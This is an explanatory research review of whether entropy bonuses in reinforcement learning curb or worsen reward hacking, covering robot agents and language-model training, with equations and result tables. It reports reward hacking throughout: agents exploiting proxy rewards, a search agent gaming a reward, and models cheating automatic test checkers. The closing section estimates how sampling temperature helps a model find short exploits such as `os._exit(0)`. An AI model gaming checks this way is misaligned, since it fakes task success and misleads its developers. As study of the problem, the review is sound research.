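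*Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards* (2021) varied how randomly agents acted in a small environment, where an adversary began to corrupt their rewards after 1,000 episodes of training. Performance fell at every exploration rate. It later recovered slightly for agents that occasionally took a random action, but not for agents that used Boltzmann probabilities. The adversary chose its attacks to reduce the agent's reward, so the results are better evidence about sabotage than about a fixed mistake in a reward function. Still, they don't support the idea that more random choices protect an agent from wrong rewards.

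Larger studies include entropy-regularized algorithms but don't test the effect of entropy. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, examined 15,247 episodes from 15 environments and five algorithms, including soft actor-critic and A3C. In controlled experiments, they varied the reward function and found that how closely it matched the true objective significantly affected how often agents exploited it. Comparing the algorithms wouldn't isolate the effect of entropy either, because they also differ in how they store data, estimate values and explore.

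Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, proposes reducing rewards wherever value estimates or simulated human raters disagree. The paper compares this method with PPO and soft actor-critic, at standard settings, on two simulated walking robots. As noise in the ratings rose from zero to 30%, average safety violations rose from 6.2 to 23.4 for the baselines but only from 0.3 to 0.4 for the new method. The baseline figures combine PPO and soft actor-critic, so they don't show which had more violations or whether entropy made a difference. In the main gridworld comparison, which did not include soft actor-critic, a standard Q-learning network entered trap states 4,290 times and the new method 274 times.

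Singha's measure of exploitation on the robots is also doubtful. Singha treats a score of about 42 on the hopping robot as the intended performance, and the baselines' movement away from that score as a sign of misalignment. But soft actor-critic scored 3,484 on the standard version of that task in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, so by Singha's measure an agent that learned to hop well would appear to be exploiting its reward.

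## Does an entropy bonus stop language models from overoptimizing a learned reward?

In the most direct test so far, an entropy bonus did not stop language models from overoptimizing a learned reward. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) trained small language models to summarize text, with an entropy bonus in place of the usual KL penalty. Many runs overoptimized. Where the bonus seemed to work, training without it did about as well. A 2026 revision added a larger model and runs that penalized entropy instead of rewarding it.

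### Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus

The policies were Pythia models, a family of open language models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, each was fine-tuned to summarize Reddit posts. A reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of summaries supplied the proxy reward. As a stand-in for the true reward, Çağatan and Akgün used the win rate, the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, picked the policy's summary over a reference summary.

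Training used RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out. Like GRPO, it judges each response against others to the same prompt, in this case by subtracting their average reward. The reward r for a summary y of a post x took one of two forms:

KL penalty: r(x, y) − β [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

Entropy bonus: r(x, y) − (β/|y|) log π(y|x)

where |y| is the length of the summary in tokens. The second form is the reward-term bonus described earlier, divided by length. It pays for the average improbability of the tokens, so the coefficient β plays the role of α for a one-token response, and a longer response has a smaller α.

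The entropy coefficients were 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the entropy per token can be at most log 50,000, or 10.8. If a policy that writes sensible summaries has an entropy of 1 per token, switching to random tokens would raise its bonus by 0.1 at the smallest coefficient and by 4.9 at the largest. The reward model's scores are normalized, so a difference of 1 is roughly one standard deviation. The increase is therefore close to nothing at the smallest coefficient, but at the largest it could outweigh a serious loss of quality.

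### The learning rate mattered more than the bonus

The table summarizes the outcomes. The learning rate sets the size of each update to the model's weights. Each run made about one pass through the data.

| Model | Learning rate | Added term | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus | Overoptimized at every coefficient |
| 1B | 10⁻⁷ | Entropy bonus | Win rate of about 50–55% in the well-behaved runs |
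| 1B | 10⁻⁷ | None | Win rate of about 50% |
| 2.8B | 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸ | Entropy bonus | Overoptimized at every coefficient |
| 2.8B | 10⁻⁶ | KL penalty | Strong results |
| 6.9B | 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷ | Entropy bonus | No immediate collapse |

The 1B model's win rate rose from 30–35% to 50–55% with an entropy bonus, and the run with a coefficient of zero achieved most or all of the same gain. The remaining gap of at most five points between single runs is too small to credit to the bonus. A tenfold cut in the learning rate separated the good 1B runs from the bad ones, and a lower learning rate limits how far the policy can move in a fixed number of updates.

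At 2.8B, none of the runs with an entropy bonus beat the starting model. The KL-penalized run did well at a learning rate 20 times the lowest one that failed with the bonus. So the bonus didn't prevent overoptimization, but it may not have caused it, since that lowest rate might also have been too high without any added term.

The 6.9B runs did not collapse early, which complicates the idea that larger models are more fragile. Their KL divergence from the starting model grew at a roughly steady rate, as it did at 1B. The 2.8B model reached almost the same divergence as the 1B model but ended up badly overoptimized. The reward models were built from the fine-tuned models, so each size probably trained against a different reward model, and the one used at 2.8B may have had an exploit that was easier to reach. The difference could also be due to chance, because Çağatan and Akgün ran each configuration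 with only one random seed.

They also tested whether the training algorithm was causing the overoptimization by cutting PPO's clipping limit on each round of updates from the usual 20% to 0.01%. In the 2.8B model, the divergence between successive versions of the policy still kept growing, and the policy eventually overoptimized. Clipping limits individual updates but never pulls the policy back, so many small updates in the same direction can still add up to a large change.

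### Did rising entropy cause the overoptimization?

The entropy bonus fell and then levelled off in the successful runs, but rose in the overoptimized runs. Çağatan and Akgün conclude that entropy makes reward hacking worse, though they acknowledge their evidence for the mechanism is correlational.

Their explanation is that the bonus rewards the policy for making its own text less probable. A KL penalty grows when the policy drifts away from the starting model, but an entropy bonus can grow too, so it can reward drift. This is plausible, but RLOO compares summaries of the same post with each other. If the whole policy becomes more random and every summary gets a larger bonus, the increase cancels out. The bonus affects an update only by favouring the less probable summaries in a group over the more probable ones.

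Overoptimization could also be the cause of higher entropy rather than its result, because a policy that has begun to write incoherent summaries will tend to be less certain about the next token, even with no bonus. The approximation from Hao and colleagues is another reason for caution, since it implies that reinforcing a rare exploit raises entropy for a while whatever the objective.

A better test is to reverse the sign of the entropy term. The reward becomes

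r(x, y) + (β/|y|) log π(y|x)

which penalizes improbable summaries. At 1B and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, where every run with an entropy bonus had overoptimized, coefficients of 0.05 and 0.1 gave stable training. With 0.05, the win rate was competitive with the KL-penalized run. A smaller coefficient left the policy too free, and coefficients of 0.2 or more held back improvement. Only the sign of the term changed, so this is the strongest evidence in the paper that the bonus itself did some of the damage.

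The result did not carry over to the 2.8B model, where no coefficient produced a stable improvement. The failures were also reversed, with small coefficients stalling learning and coefficients of 0.1 or more leading to overoptimization. Minimizing entropy doesn't by itself prevent overoptimization, because a policy that writes the same high-scoring bad summary every time has almost no entropy. But that doesn't explain why a very small penalty would stop the policy from learning.

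At a coefficient of 0.01 and an entropy of 1 per token, the entropy term is about 0.01, so reversing its sign changes the reward by about 0.02. With this coefficient, the 2.8B model overoptimized under the bonus and stalled under the penalty. Such a small change in the reward seems unlikely to cause such a large difference, which may instead come from variation between runs. If so, the contrast at 1B also needs to be repeated with several seeds before it counts as strong evidence.

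### How far the result extends

The experiment used one summarization dataset and one family of small models, with summaries of at most 53 tokens. Its findings may not apply to large models trained on long reasoning problems with automatically checked rewards. GPT-4o-mini's preferences also only approximate human ones, and the win rate doesn't distinguish losses caused by exploiting the reward model from losses caused by incoherence.

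The evaluation also used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Like soft actor-critic's evaluation at the mean action, this removes any direct benefit of randomness, so the win rates reflect only the bonus's effect on training.

No run used a textbook entropy bonus as strong as the KL penalty that worked, either. The KL penalty had a coefficient of 0.05 and was not divided by length, but the entropy bonus was. For a 50-token summary, the largest entropy coefficient, 0.5, is therefore 0.01 per unit of log-probability, one-fifth of the KL coefficient.

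But a stronger bonus would probably have been worse. With a coefficient of 0.5, random tokens already earn a bonus 4.9 higher than sensible text does. If the bonus used the KL coefficient of 0.05 and weren't divided by length, the gain for a 50-token summary would be 0.05 × 50 × 9.8, or about 25 standard deviations of reward. No realistic reward model would penalize gibberish that heavily, so the policy that maximized this objective would write gibberish.

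### SimPO has the same target but learns from fixed data

Çağatan and Akgün expected the bonus to work because Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), which can be derived from maximum-entropy RL, is successful. SimPO is an offline method that trains a policy directly on recorded preferences, without a separate reward model or newly generated responses. RLOO is online, meaning that it learns from responses the policy generates during training.

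The derivation starts with the rearranged Boltzmann formula from earlier:

r(x, y) = α log π(y|x) + α log Z(x)

Preference data are usually modelled with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to y₂ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Substituting the first equation into the second cancels α log Z(x), which would be impractical to compute, and leaves

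P(y₁ preferred) = σ(α log π(y₁|x) − α log π(y₂|x)).

The policy can therefore learn from preferences without a separate reward model. SimPO replaces α with β/|y| and subtracts a margin γ, so that the policy has to separate the two responses by more than a minimum amount. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l, the loss is

−log σ[ (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ ].

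This argument has a gap, because α log Z(x) doesn't cancel between two responses of different lengths if α depends on length. Directly maximizing reward plus the length-normalized entropy adds a term, β(1/|y_w| − 1/|y_l|), inside the σ. For responses of 30 and 50 tokens, this term is only 0.013β, while a difference of 0.2 in average log-probability per token contributes 0.2β. The online updates leave out the same term, because the trainer treats the bonus as a fixed number when it calculates the gradient. Apart from the margin, SimPO and the online method therefore have the same target policy, and the difference in their results must come from how they optimize for it.

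The online method samples new summaries, and the reward model scores them even if they differ greatly from the summaries it was trained on. If one of the new summaries is an exploit, the next update makes it more likely. SimPO only compares responses already in the dataset. It can still raise the probability of other text as a side effect, but it never gives a new exploit a high score.

Çağatan and Akgün suggest that the margin helps too. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a related offline method, uses a starting model as its reference. The reference model's contribution to the DPO loss stayed within a narrow range during training on Pythia 1B, so a constant margin may have much of the same effect.

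Their SimPO runs make the difference between offline and online training look smaller. On Pythia 1B with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which works well for DPO, SimPO overoptimized at every margin they tried, and larger margins made it worse. It performed much better at 2 × 10⁻⁷. The online entropy bonus also failed on this model at 10⁻⁶ and did reasonably well at 10⁻⁷. SimPO therefore depended on small updates too, though offline training may well be safer.

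SimPO's success is weak evidence that randomness prevents exploitation. Suppose the data contain a single comparison between two responses. The loss is 0.127 when the quantity inside σ is 2 and 0.007 when it is 5, and for any β it keeps falling as the policy moves more probability from the rejected response to the preferred one. The entropy term would balance the reward only if the data contained enough repeated comparisons to show that people sometimes choose the other response. With one label per pair, the policy stops short of near certainty more because training ends than because of β.

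### Weighted entropy and a pessimistic reward

A modified entropy term has produced better results. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, use weighted entropy, which multiplies each response's contribution by a weight w(y):

H_w(π) = −Σ w(y) π(y|x) log π(y|x)

Setting every weight to 1 gives Shannon entropy. Rashidinejad and Tian recommend w(y) = 1/|y|, partly because it discourages long responses. This weighting also improves their performance guarantee, which subtracts a term proportional to the comparison policy's entropy. With Shannon entropy, that term can grow in proportion to response length. For 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the maximum Shannon entropy is about 11,500, while the paper's upper bound on the length-weighted entropy is log(1,000 × 100,000), or about 18.

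This is the same entropy term that Çağatan and Akgün used online. The new method, called POWER, differs in where its reward comes from. Its policy maximizes the worst case over reward functions r:

max over π, min over r of { L(r) + η [ E_π(r) − E_π′(r) + β H_w(π) ] }

Here L(r) measures how badly r fits the recorded preferences, π′ is a baseline policy and η sets the degree of pessimism. The adversary chooses a reward that gives the policy a low score, but is penalized for contradicting the data. It can therefore assign a low reward to a response that people have rarely compared with others, but not to one that they have clearly preferred many times. Preference data did not constrain the adversary in the earlier robustness theorems.

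Solving this problem gives a loss much like SimPO's, but it includes the missing length term and also rewards imitating the preferred responses. The imitation term comes from the baseline π′, which Rashidinejad and Tian set to the distribution of preferred responses in the data.

Their simplest example shows which part gives the protection. There are three possible responses, each one token long. One is good, with a true reward of 1, and the data cover it thoroughly. Another is bad, with a true reward of 0, and the data compare it with the good one only about once. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a person making that comparison picks the bad response 27% of the time. At least 10% of datasets contain exactly one such comparison and have the bad response winning it. In those cases, DPO and SimPO both lose more than 0.15 of true reward compared with the best policy available to them, whatever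 the value of β.

For every positive β, POWER finds the best policy if η is above 4.72/(N − 4.72), where N is the number of comparisons. For 100 comparisons, the threshold is about 0.05. All the responses have the same length, so if η is zero, POWER becomes SimPO without a margin and fails. In this example the imitation term prevents the exploit, and changing the weight on entropy makes no difference.

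Rashidinejad and Tian tested the method on 8-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The length control removes the advantage of longer answers. Helpsteer2 and Zephyr are two training setups, with about 7,000 and 61,000 preference pairs respectively. The base models learned from existing preference data, while the instruct models learned from responses they had generated before training began.

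| Setup | Starting model | DPO | SimPO | POWER | POWER-DL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpsteer2, base | 8.0% | 18.5% | 25.4% | 29.6% | 31.5% |
| Helpsteer2, instruct | 33.4% | 40.9% | 43.2% | 43.5% | 47.2% |
| Zephyr, base | 4.8% | 22.5% | 24.4% | 23.7% | 27.0% |
| Zephyr, instruct | 33.4% | 44.2% | 43.2% | 46.9% | 49.0% |

POWER-DL adds dynamic labels, which adjust the recorded preferences during training so that rarely compared pairs have little effect. This addresses the reverse mistake, in which a good response loses a comparison by chance and training steers the policy away from it. POWER alone fails on an example of this kind. POWER-DL scored best in all four setups. It also maintained or improved accuracy on school mathematics problems, whereas SimPO sometimes reduced it sharply.

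The comparison between POWER and SimPO is closer to a test of the weighted-entropy method without dynamic labels. POWER did clearly better than SimPO in two setups, about the same in one and slightly worse in the other. Both methods use length-normalized log-probabilities, so the gains don't show that weighting the entropy helped. The theorem also doesn't cover the settings behind these scores, because it sets β to 1/√N, which is about 0.004 for 61,000 pairs, while the search in the experiments covered values from 1 to 20.

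The two papers also define reward hacking differently. Rashidinejad and Tian study errors that arise because some responses have too few comparisons, which more data would correct. But if people consistently prefer confident summaries to accurate ones, the preference data will cover the exploit well, and the adversary will have to choose a reward that fits that preference. They leave the combination of sampling error and a misspecified reward to future work.

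### Other results from 2026

No direct replication of the Pythia experiment appears to have been published. The measurements in *Pessimism's Paradox* give little support to its claim that low entropy causes reward hacking, which seems to conflict with the Pythia result. Its three checkpoints began online training with almost identical entropies, between 0.81 and 0.82 per token, but the paper's measure of cumulative damage ranged from 31 to 146 across them. The most damaged checkpoint gained a little entropy during training. Its answers were also closer to the reward model's training data than the other checkpoints' answers were, although the proposed mechanism requires them to be further away.

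The online phase also penalized the more conservative checkpoints more for moving away from where they started, which could itself have affected the result. Three checkpoints would be in perfect increasing order by chance one time in six, too often to support the paper's claim of statistical significance.

A different regularizer is more directly connected to errors in the reward model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* steers training towards flat regions, where small changes to the policy's weights have little effect on the objective. A policy in such a region can still be nearly deterministic, because this kind of flatness is unrelated to a flat distribution over tokens. The paper derives a link between flatness and the reward model's accuracy, and in its RLHF experiments, gradient size correlated with that accuracy. Penalizing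 large gradients also raised the win rate judged by a GPT model.

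## Can the entropy bonus itself distort training?

An entropy bonus adds to the reward, and a policy can sometimes earn more of it by neglecting its task. This can happen even when the proxy reward is correct, because the error comes from the bonus itself. Simulated robots have delayed finishing an episode to keep collecting the bonus. In language models, a bonus summed over tokens favours longer responses, and a fixed coefficient tends to be either too small to have much effect or large enough to fill the text with noise.

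### Delaying the end of an episode to collect entropy

Soft actor-critic includes entropy in both the actor's update and the critic's estimates. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, call the actor's term the entropy cost and the critic's term the entropy reward. An agent collects the entropy reward at every step until the episode ends, so the reward favours long episodes when entropy is positive and short ones when it is negative. Yu and colleagues call this effect reward inflation.

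Their simplest test is a chain of five positions. The agent starts at the left end, and the episode finishes when it reaches the right end or after 50 steps. The agent receives a reward of −0.05 for each step that leaves it short of the right end. An action is a number from −1 to 1, and only numbers of 0.8 or more move the agent right.

This comparison of two policies uses α = 0.2 and ignores discounting. The direct policy always moves right, choosing uniformly between 0.8 and 1, which gives an entropy of log 0.2, or −1.61, per step. The wandering policy chooses uniformly from the whole range, which gives an entropy of log 2, or 0.69, per step, and it almost never reaches the right end.

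| Policy | Steps | Task reward | Entropy × α | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4 | −0.15 | −1.3 | −1.4 |
| Wandering | 50 | −2.5 | +6.9 | +4.4 |

The wandering policy earns much less task reward but a higher total. It beats the direct policy whenever α is above about 0.057.

Yu and colleagues compared soft actor-critic with two variants. SACLite removes entropy from the critic's estimates but keeps it in the actor's update, much as A3C does. SACZero keeps entropy in the critic's estimates but subtracts its running average, so a step with average entropy receives no bonus. With α fixed, soft actor-critic made almost no progress on the chain, while both variants learned to finish it. When α was tuned automatically, soft actor-critic eventually succeeded too, but it learned more slowly because α first had to fall.

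A two-legged walking robot showed the same problem in a more natural task. It could earn up to 300 for reaching a distant goal and lost 100 if it fell, which ended the episode. Under soft actor-critic, the robot learned to do the splits and stay on the ground, collecting entropy reward until the 1,600-step limit. The penalty for falling also favours a safe pose, but the two variants faced the same penalty and soon stopped doing the splits. The entropy reward began to fade after about 1.2 million training steps, yet the robot was still struggling to recover at 2 million. This behaviour resembles reward exploitation, but the faulty reward was the entropy term.

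Negative entropy creates the opposite incentive. Suppose the policy of a robot with six joints has an entropy of −6, soft actor-critic's default target, and α is 0.2. The entropy term then subtracts 1.2 from the robot's reward at each step. If the robot receives only 1 per step for staying upright, it can raise its total by falling over early.

If a task never ends, adding the same amount to the reward at every step doesn't change which policy is best. All three algorithms solved an endless version of the chain. But soft actor-critic did much worse than SACLite on two endless tasks with a robot arm, pushing a box and picking one up. On the pushing task, SACZero did about as well as SACLite, which suggests that shifts in the average entropy disrupted the critic's learning. On the picking task, SACZero did worse than SACLite, so differences in entropy between situations probably also drew the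 agent away from the task.

The harm appeared only on some tasks. On four standard running and hopping robots, the three algorithms performed about equally. On eight other control tasks, SACLite did much better on three and about the same on the rest. Yu and colleagues also ran six navigation tasks that allowed one safety violation per 2,000 steps on average. Both variants met the limit by the end of training, but soft actor-critic struggled to do so on the two tasks that involved pushing an object.

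SACLite also seemed to keep the robustness that people credit to maximum-entropy RL. When an obstacle appeared only after training, SACLite scored 9.68 and soft actor-critic scored 9.46, a small difference on one small task. The robustness theorems can't explain SACLite's result because they concern policies that maximize reward plus entropy over whole episodes, which SACLite doesn't do.

### Longer responses collect more entropy

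A language model ends a response by choosing an end token, so its choice is much like the agent's on the chain. Entropy over tokens is never negative, so a bonus on the whole response can only favour continuing. If α is 0.001 and each further token has an entropy of 0.5, another 200 tokens add 0.1 to the expected reward. *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, uses a length penalty of at most 0.1, which this bonus would cancel.

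Dividing the bonus by the number of tokens removes the reward for length itself, but the bonus still rewards any added text that is more random than the rest. If a 100-token answer has an average entropy of 0.2 per token, adding 100 tokens of rambling at 1.0 would raise the average to 0.6. Adding a careful calculation, in which nearly every token is predictable from the ones before it, would lower the average.

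Responses can grow longer even when the bonus doesn't directly reward length. Shen put the entropy term in the loss, where it gives the model no credit for generating more tokens. With a constant coefficient, entropy still rose sharply midway through training, and the responses grew longer with repeated reasoning that didn't improve test scores. Shen suggests that a less certain model tends to keep writing. One possible reason is that the bonus flattens the token distribution, which can make the end token less likely. If its probability at a natural stopping point falls from 99% to 95%, the model becomes five times as likely to continue.

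### Entropy collapse and the price of a higher score

Developers add an entropy bonus to language-model training mainly to prevent entropy collapse. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted a simple law to runs without any entropy control:

R = −a·exp(H) + b

Here R is the score on validation problems, H is the policy entropy, and a and b are positive constants fitted to the data. When entropy reaches zero, the score reaches a ceiling of b − a.

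The slope of the curve, −a·exp(H), shows how fast the score rises as the policy loses entropy. If a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, the law gives a score of 26% at H = 1, 47% at H = 0.5 and 60% at H = 0. The score therefore rises by 21 percentage points as entropy falls from 1 to 0.5, but by only 13 as it falls from 0.5 to 0.

According to a 2025 summary on Leon Ericsson's blog, the paper's experiments covered 11 models and three training algorithms. In the first twelfth of training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gains. Constants fitted to the first 36 steps predicted scores over the next 200 with an error of about 1%. For a given model and dataset, the constants stayed the same whichever algorithm the researchers used.

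The law describes training in which entropy isn't controlled, but it doesn't show that a model must lose entropy to improve. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) adjusted the entropy coefficient during training to keep a 7-billion-parameter model near its starting entropy. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition kept rising and passed that of a model whose entropy had collapsed. Across seven benchmarks, the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy ranged from −0.89 to 0.63.

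Low entropy doesn't always ruin training. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares several training methods, one of which drove entropy close to zero early on. The 7-billion-parameter model trained this way still solved 71.0% of the problems in MATH500, a standard mathematics test, compared with 77.2% for the best method.

Cui and colleagues' law also doesn't distinguish between ways of earning the score. If the validation problems use the same checker as training, an exploit that fools the checker raises R just as an honest solution does, so the gain in R that accompanies falling entropy may come from either.

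### Why positively rewarded tokens drive the fall

Cui and colleagues' derivation shows that entropy falls when more probable tokens tend to have higher advantages. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 80% and another 20%, so the entropy is 0.50 nats. Reinforcing the likelier token until it reaches 90% lowers the entropy to 0.33. Penalizing it until it falls to 70% raises the entropy to 0.61.

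Because models mostly sample tokens they already favour, training on correct responses tends to lower entropy and training on incorrect ones tends to raise it. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, but the two effects don't cancel, because a capable model's favoured tokens are more common in correct responses than in incorrect ones. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance between a token's log-probability and its advantage stayed mostly positive throughout training. Jin and colleagues likewise identified tokens with positive advantages as the main cause of entropy collapse, and controlled entropy by reweighting those tokens in the loss.

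The limits that PPO and GRPO put on changes in a token's probability also bias entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it, even when rewards are random. Falling entropy therefore does not prove that a model has found behavior worth repeating.

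Shen proved that, without entropy regularization, the size of the policy gradient is at most twice the policy's entropy. Once entropy collapses, further training can therefore barely change the policy, whether it has settled on intended solutions or on an exploit.

An entropy bonus can relieve some of these problems. After ordinary GRPO training, Jin and colleagues' model assigned higher probabilities to both correct and incorrect answers, and the gap between the two narrowed. A negative entropy coefficient made this overconfidence worse. Coefficients of 0.001 and 0.002 reduced it, and 0.002 reduced it more.

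### Why a fixed coefficient is hard to set

In *Magistral*, Mistral trained a 3-billion-parameter model with the same entropy coefficient on two datasets. Entropy fell despite the bonus when the data was mathematics alone, and exploded when the data also included code. The report doesn't explain the difference, but it shows that a developer can't choose a coefficient on one dataset and rely on it for another. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, in *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, also found that a fixed coefficient was unstable across tasks and models.

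Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, blame the large number of very unlikely tokens for the distortion. The derivative of entropy with respect to a token's probability is −(1 + log π(a)). This is about +20 for a token with a probability of one in a billion and about −0.9 for a token with a probability of 90%, so the bonus favours moving probability from the likely token to the unlikely one. Qwen2.5-7B has a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, but on average fewer than five of them had a probability above one in a million. The bonus applies at every token, so its effect accumulates over a response of several thousand tokens. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, a coefficient of 0.05 could drive the policy to uniform.

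This argument makes the initial pressure look larger than it is. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the actual update also depends on how the model's weights change its probabilities. Training changes the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities, and Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, give the derivative of entropy with respect to a token's score as

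−p (log p + H)

where p is the token's probability. The factor p makes the push on a very unlikely token tiny.

But the push grows as those tokens become more likely. Suppose a model spreads a small total probability m evenly over 150,000 useless tokens and gives the rest to one good token. Adding up the derivatives for the useless tokens gives m × (log(150,000/m) − H):

| Total probability of useless tokens | Combined push from the bonus |
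|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.002 |
| 1% | 0.16 |
| 10% | 1.27 |

When the probability of useless tokens rises a thousandfold, the entropy bonus's push toward them grows about 600 times. This could explain why the same bonus seems harmless for a while and then dominates training. The reward normally opposes this push because useless tokens spoil answers, and its opposition also grows as they become more common. But once every response in a group fails, GRPO's advantages are all zero, so nothing opposes the bonus.

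Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes both failures in a 4-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions by searching. Without a bonus, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, and learning stalled. Entropy still collapsed with a small bonus, while a large one led the model to increase its reward by raising entropy, which produced incoherent text. Verma concludes that no fixed bonus was stable, because the pressure towards collapse kept changing during training. These are one practitioner's runs on small models, but they are consistent with Mistral's experience and with Shen's constant-coefficient run, where entropy was stable at first and then fluctuated sharply after about 200 steps.

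### Clamping, clipping and adaptive coefficients

In one set of experiments, Shen's clamped entropy, which ignores the least likely tokens, excluded a third of the vocabulary. That still leaves about 100,000 tokens, and the maximum entropy per token falls only from 11.9 to 11.5, so clamping alone seems unlikely to remove most of the pressure towards useless tokens. Shen combined it with an adaptive coefficient that steers entropy towards a target band. Averaging the scores on six mathematics tests gives:

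| Starting model | GRPO | GRPO with a fixed bonus | Shen's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 45.0% | 45.2% | 46.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 61.6% | 62.5% | 64.4% |

In a separate comparison, the adaptive coefficient prevented the growth in entropy and response length, but it didn't improve accuracy over a constant coefficient.

Jin and colleagues used a simpler rule that applies the bonus only while entropy is below a threshold and raises its coefficient by a fixed amount at each step until entropy recovers. *EntroPIC* holds entropy at a chosen target with a proportional–integral controller, the kind of feedback device that keeps an oven at a set temperature. It does this partly by giving less weight to likely tokens with positive advantages.

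Another remedy is to raise the upper clipping limit instead of adding a bonus. With the usual limit of 20%, the training objective gives no incentive to raise a token's probability from 1% to above 1.2% in one round of updates. A limit of 28% moves that threshold to 1.28%, so rare tokens that earn a reward can become common sooner. Mistral found this more stable than a bonus on both of its datasets and adjusted the limit between 26% and 28% while training its larger model. But the change helps any rare token that earns a reward, including one that begins an exploit. If an exploit's probability rose by the full limit each round, it would grow from 0.1% to 10% in about 19 rounds instead of 25.

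Jin and colleagues found that a higher limit can also overshoot, making entropy rise during training, and that more updates on each batch of responses sped up the rise. Chen and colleagues instead use a higher limit for rare tokens and a lower one for common tokens, and change the limits during training to raise or lower entropy as needed. In Verma's runs, raising the limit only delayed the collapse.

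Verma's runs became stable with Clip-Cov, one of two methods that Cui and colleagues introduced. Clip-Cov skips the update for a small fraction of the tokens whose probability and advantage are most strongly linked. The other method, KL-Cov, applies a KL penalty to such tokens instead. In Verma's search agent, entropy under Clip-Cov fell slowly from about 0.73 towards 0.64 without an entropy bonus.

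Other results for Clip-Cov and KL-Cov conflict. verl's *Recipe* (2025), the page for these methods in an open-source training library, reports average scores on Qwen2.5-7B of 38.6% for GRPO, 40.4% for Clip-Cov and 40.6% for KL-Cov. Hu and colleagues retrained the same model on a partly different set of tests and got 41.2% for GRPO and 39.3% for both Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% on MATH500 to 0.2% within 400 steps. Its responses had grown to the length limit, and nearly all had stopped giving a final answer in the required format. By then most updates carried no reward signal, so Clip-Cov had almost nothing to act on.

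Hu and colleagues encourage variety between whole responses instead of between tokens. For each training prompt, the model writes half of its responses with a random seed number added to the prompt and half without. Training rewards low entropy in the seeded responses and, more weakly, high entropy in the others. The model can then learn a different line of reasoning for each seed while remaining confident within each one. This raised the average score from 45.0% to 49.1% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but by only 0.2 points on Qwen2.5-7B.

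These language-model studies mostly measure accuracy and diversity, not exploitation. A stable entropy curve or a higher test score doesn't show whether a model exploits its checker less often. The closest evidence comes from Jin and colleagues, who found a gap between training and test results. Making more updates on each batch raised the training reward, but average accuracy on new mathematics problems improved by less than one point, and the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts fell. They attribute this to overfitting and didn't look for exploits.

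Verma did encounter an exploit, in a run where the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The reward function had rewarded search behaviour separately from correct answers. Verma fixed this by making the reward for search behaviour depend on the answer being correct, which changed the proxy reward but not the entropy term.

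## Do exploration and sampling temperature change how often models cheat automatic checks?

Extra randomness could increase cheating on test suites and answer checkers if it helps a model discover exploits. No published experiment appears to have trained the same model against a faulty checker at several entropy coefficients or sampling temperatures and counted how often it cheated. The closest experiments vary the starting model, the number of attempts at each problem, or the sampling temperature after training.

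### Training can only reinforce an exploit that the model has tried

If a model uses an exploit with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one exploit in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Exploit's probability per attempt | At least one in 8 attempts | At least one in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47.4% |

These figures are for one problem, but training covers many. A run with 256 attempts per step makes 25,600 attempts in 100 steps. An exploit with a probability of 0.1% would appear about 26 times, so extra randomness is hardly necessary to find it. An exploit with a probability of one in a million would have only a 2.5% chance of appearing even once.

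Temperature can matter a great deal for exploits that rare. If the exploit depends on a single choice between two tokens, raising T from 1 to 1.5 increases its probability from one in a million to about one in 10,000, and the chance of finding it within 100 steps from 2.5% to 92%. An exploit as short as `os._exit(0)` keeps most of this gain. But if the exploit needs another 200 tokens after the first choice, and the model gets each of them right 99% of the time at T = 1, the higher temperature causes more mistakes in those tokens and makes the complete exploit about 12 times less likely than at T = 1. An entropy bonus also flattens token probabilities, so it should likewise help a model find short exploits and make long, exact ones harder to find.

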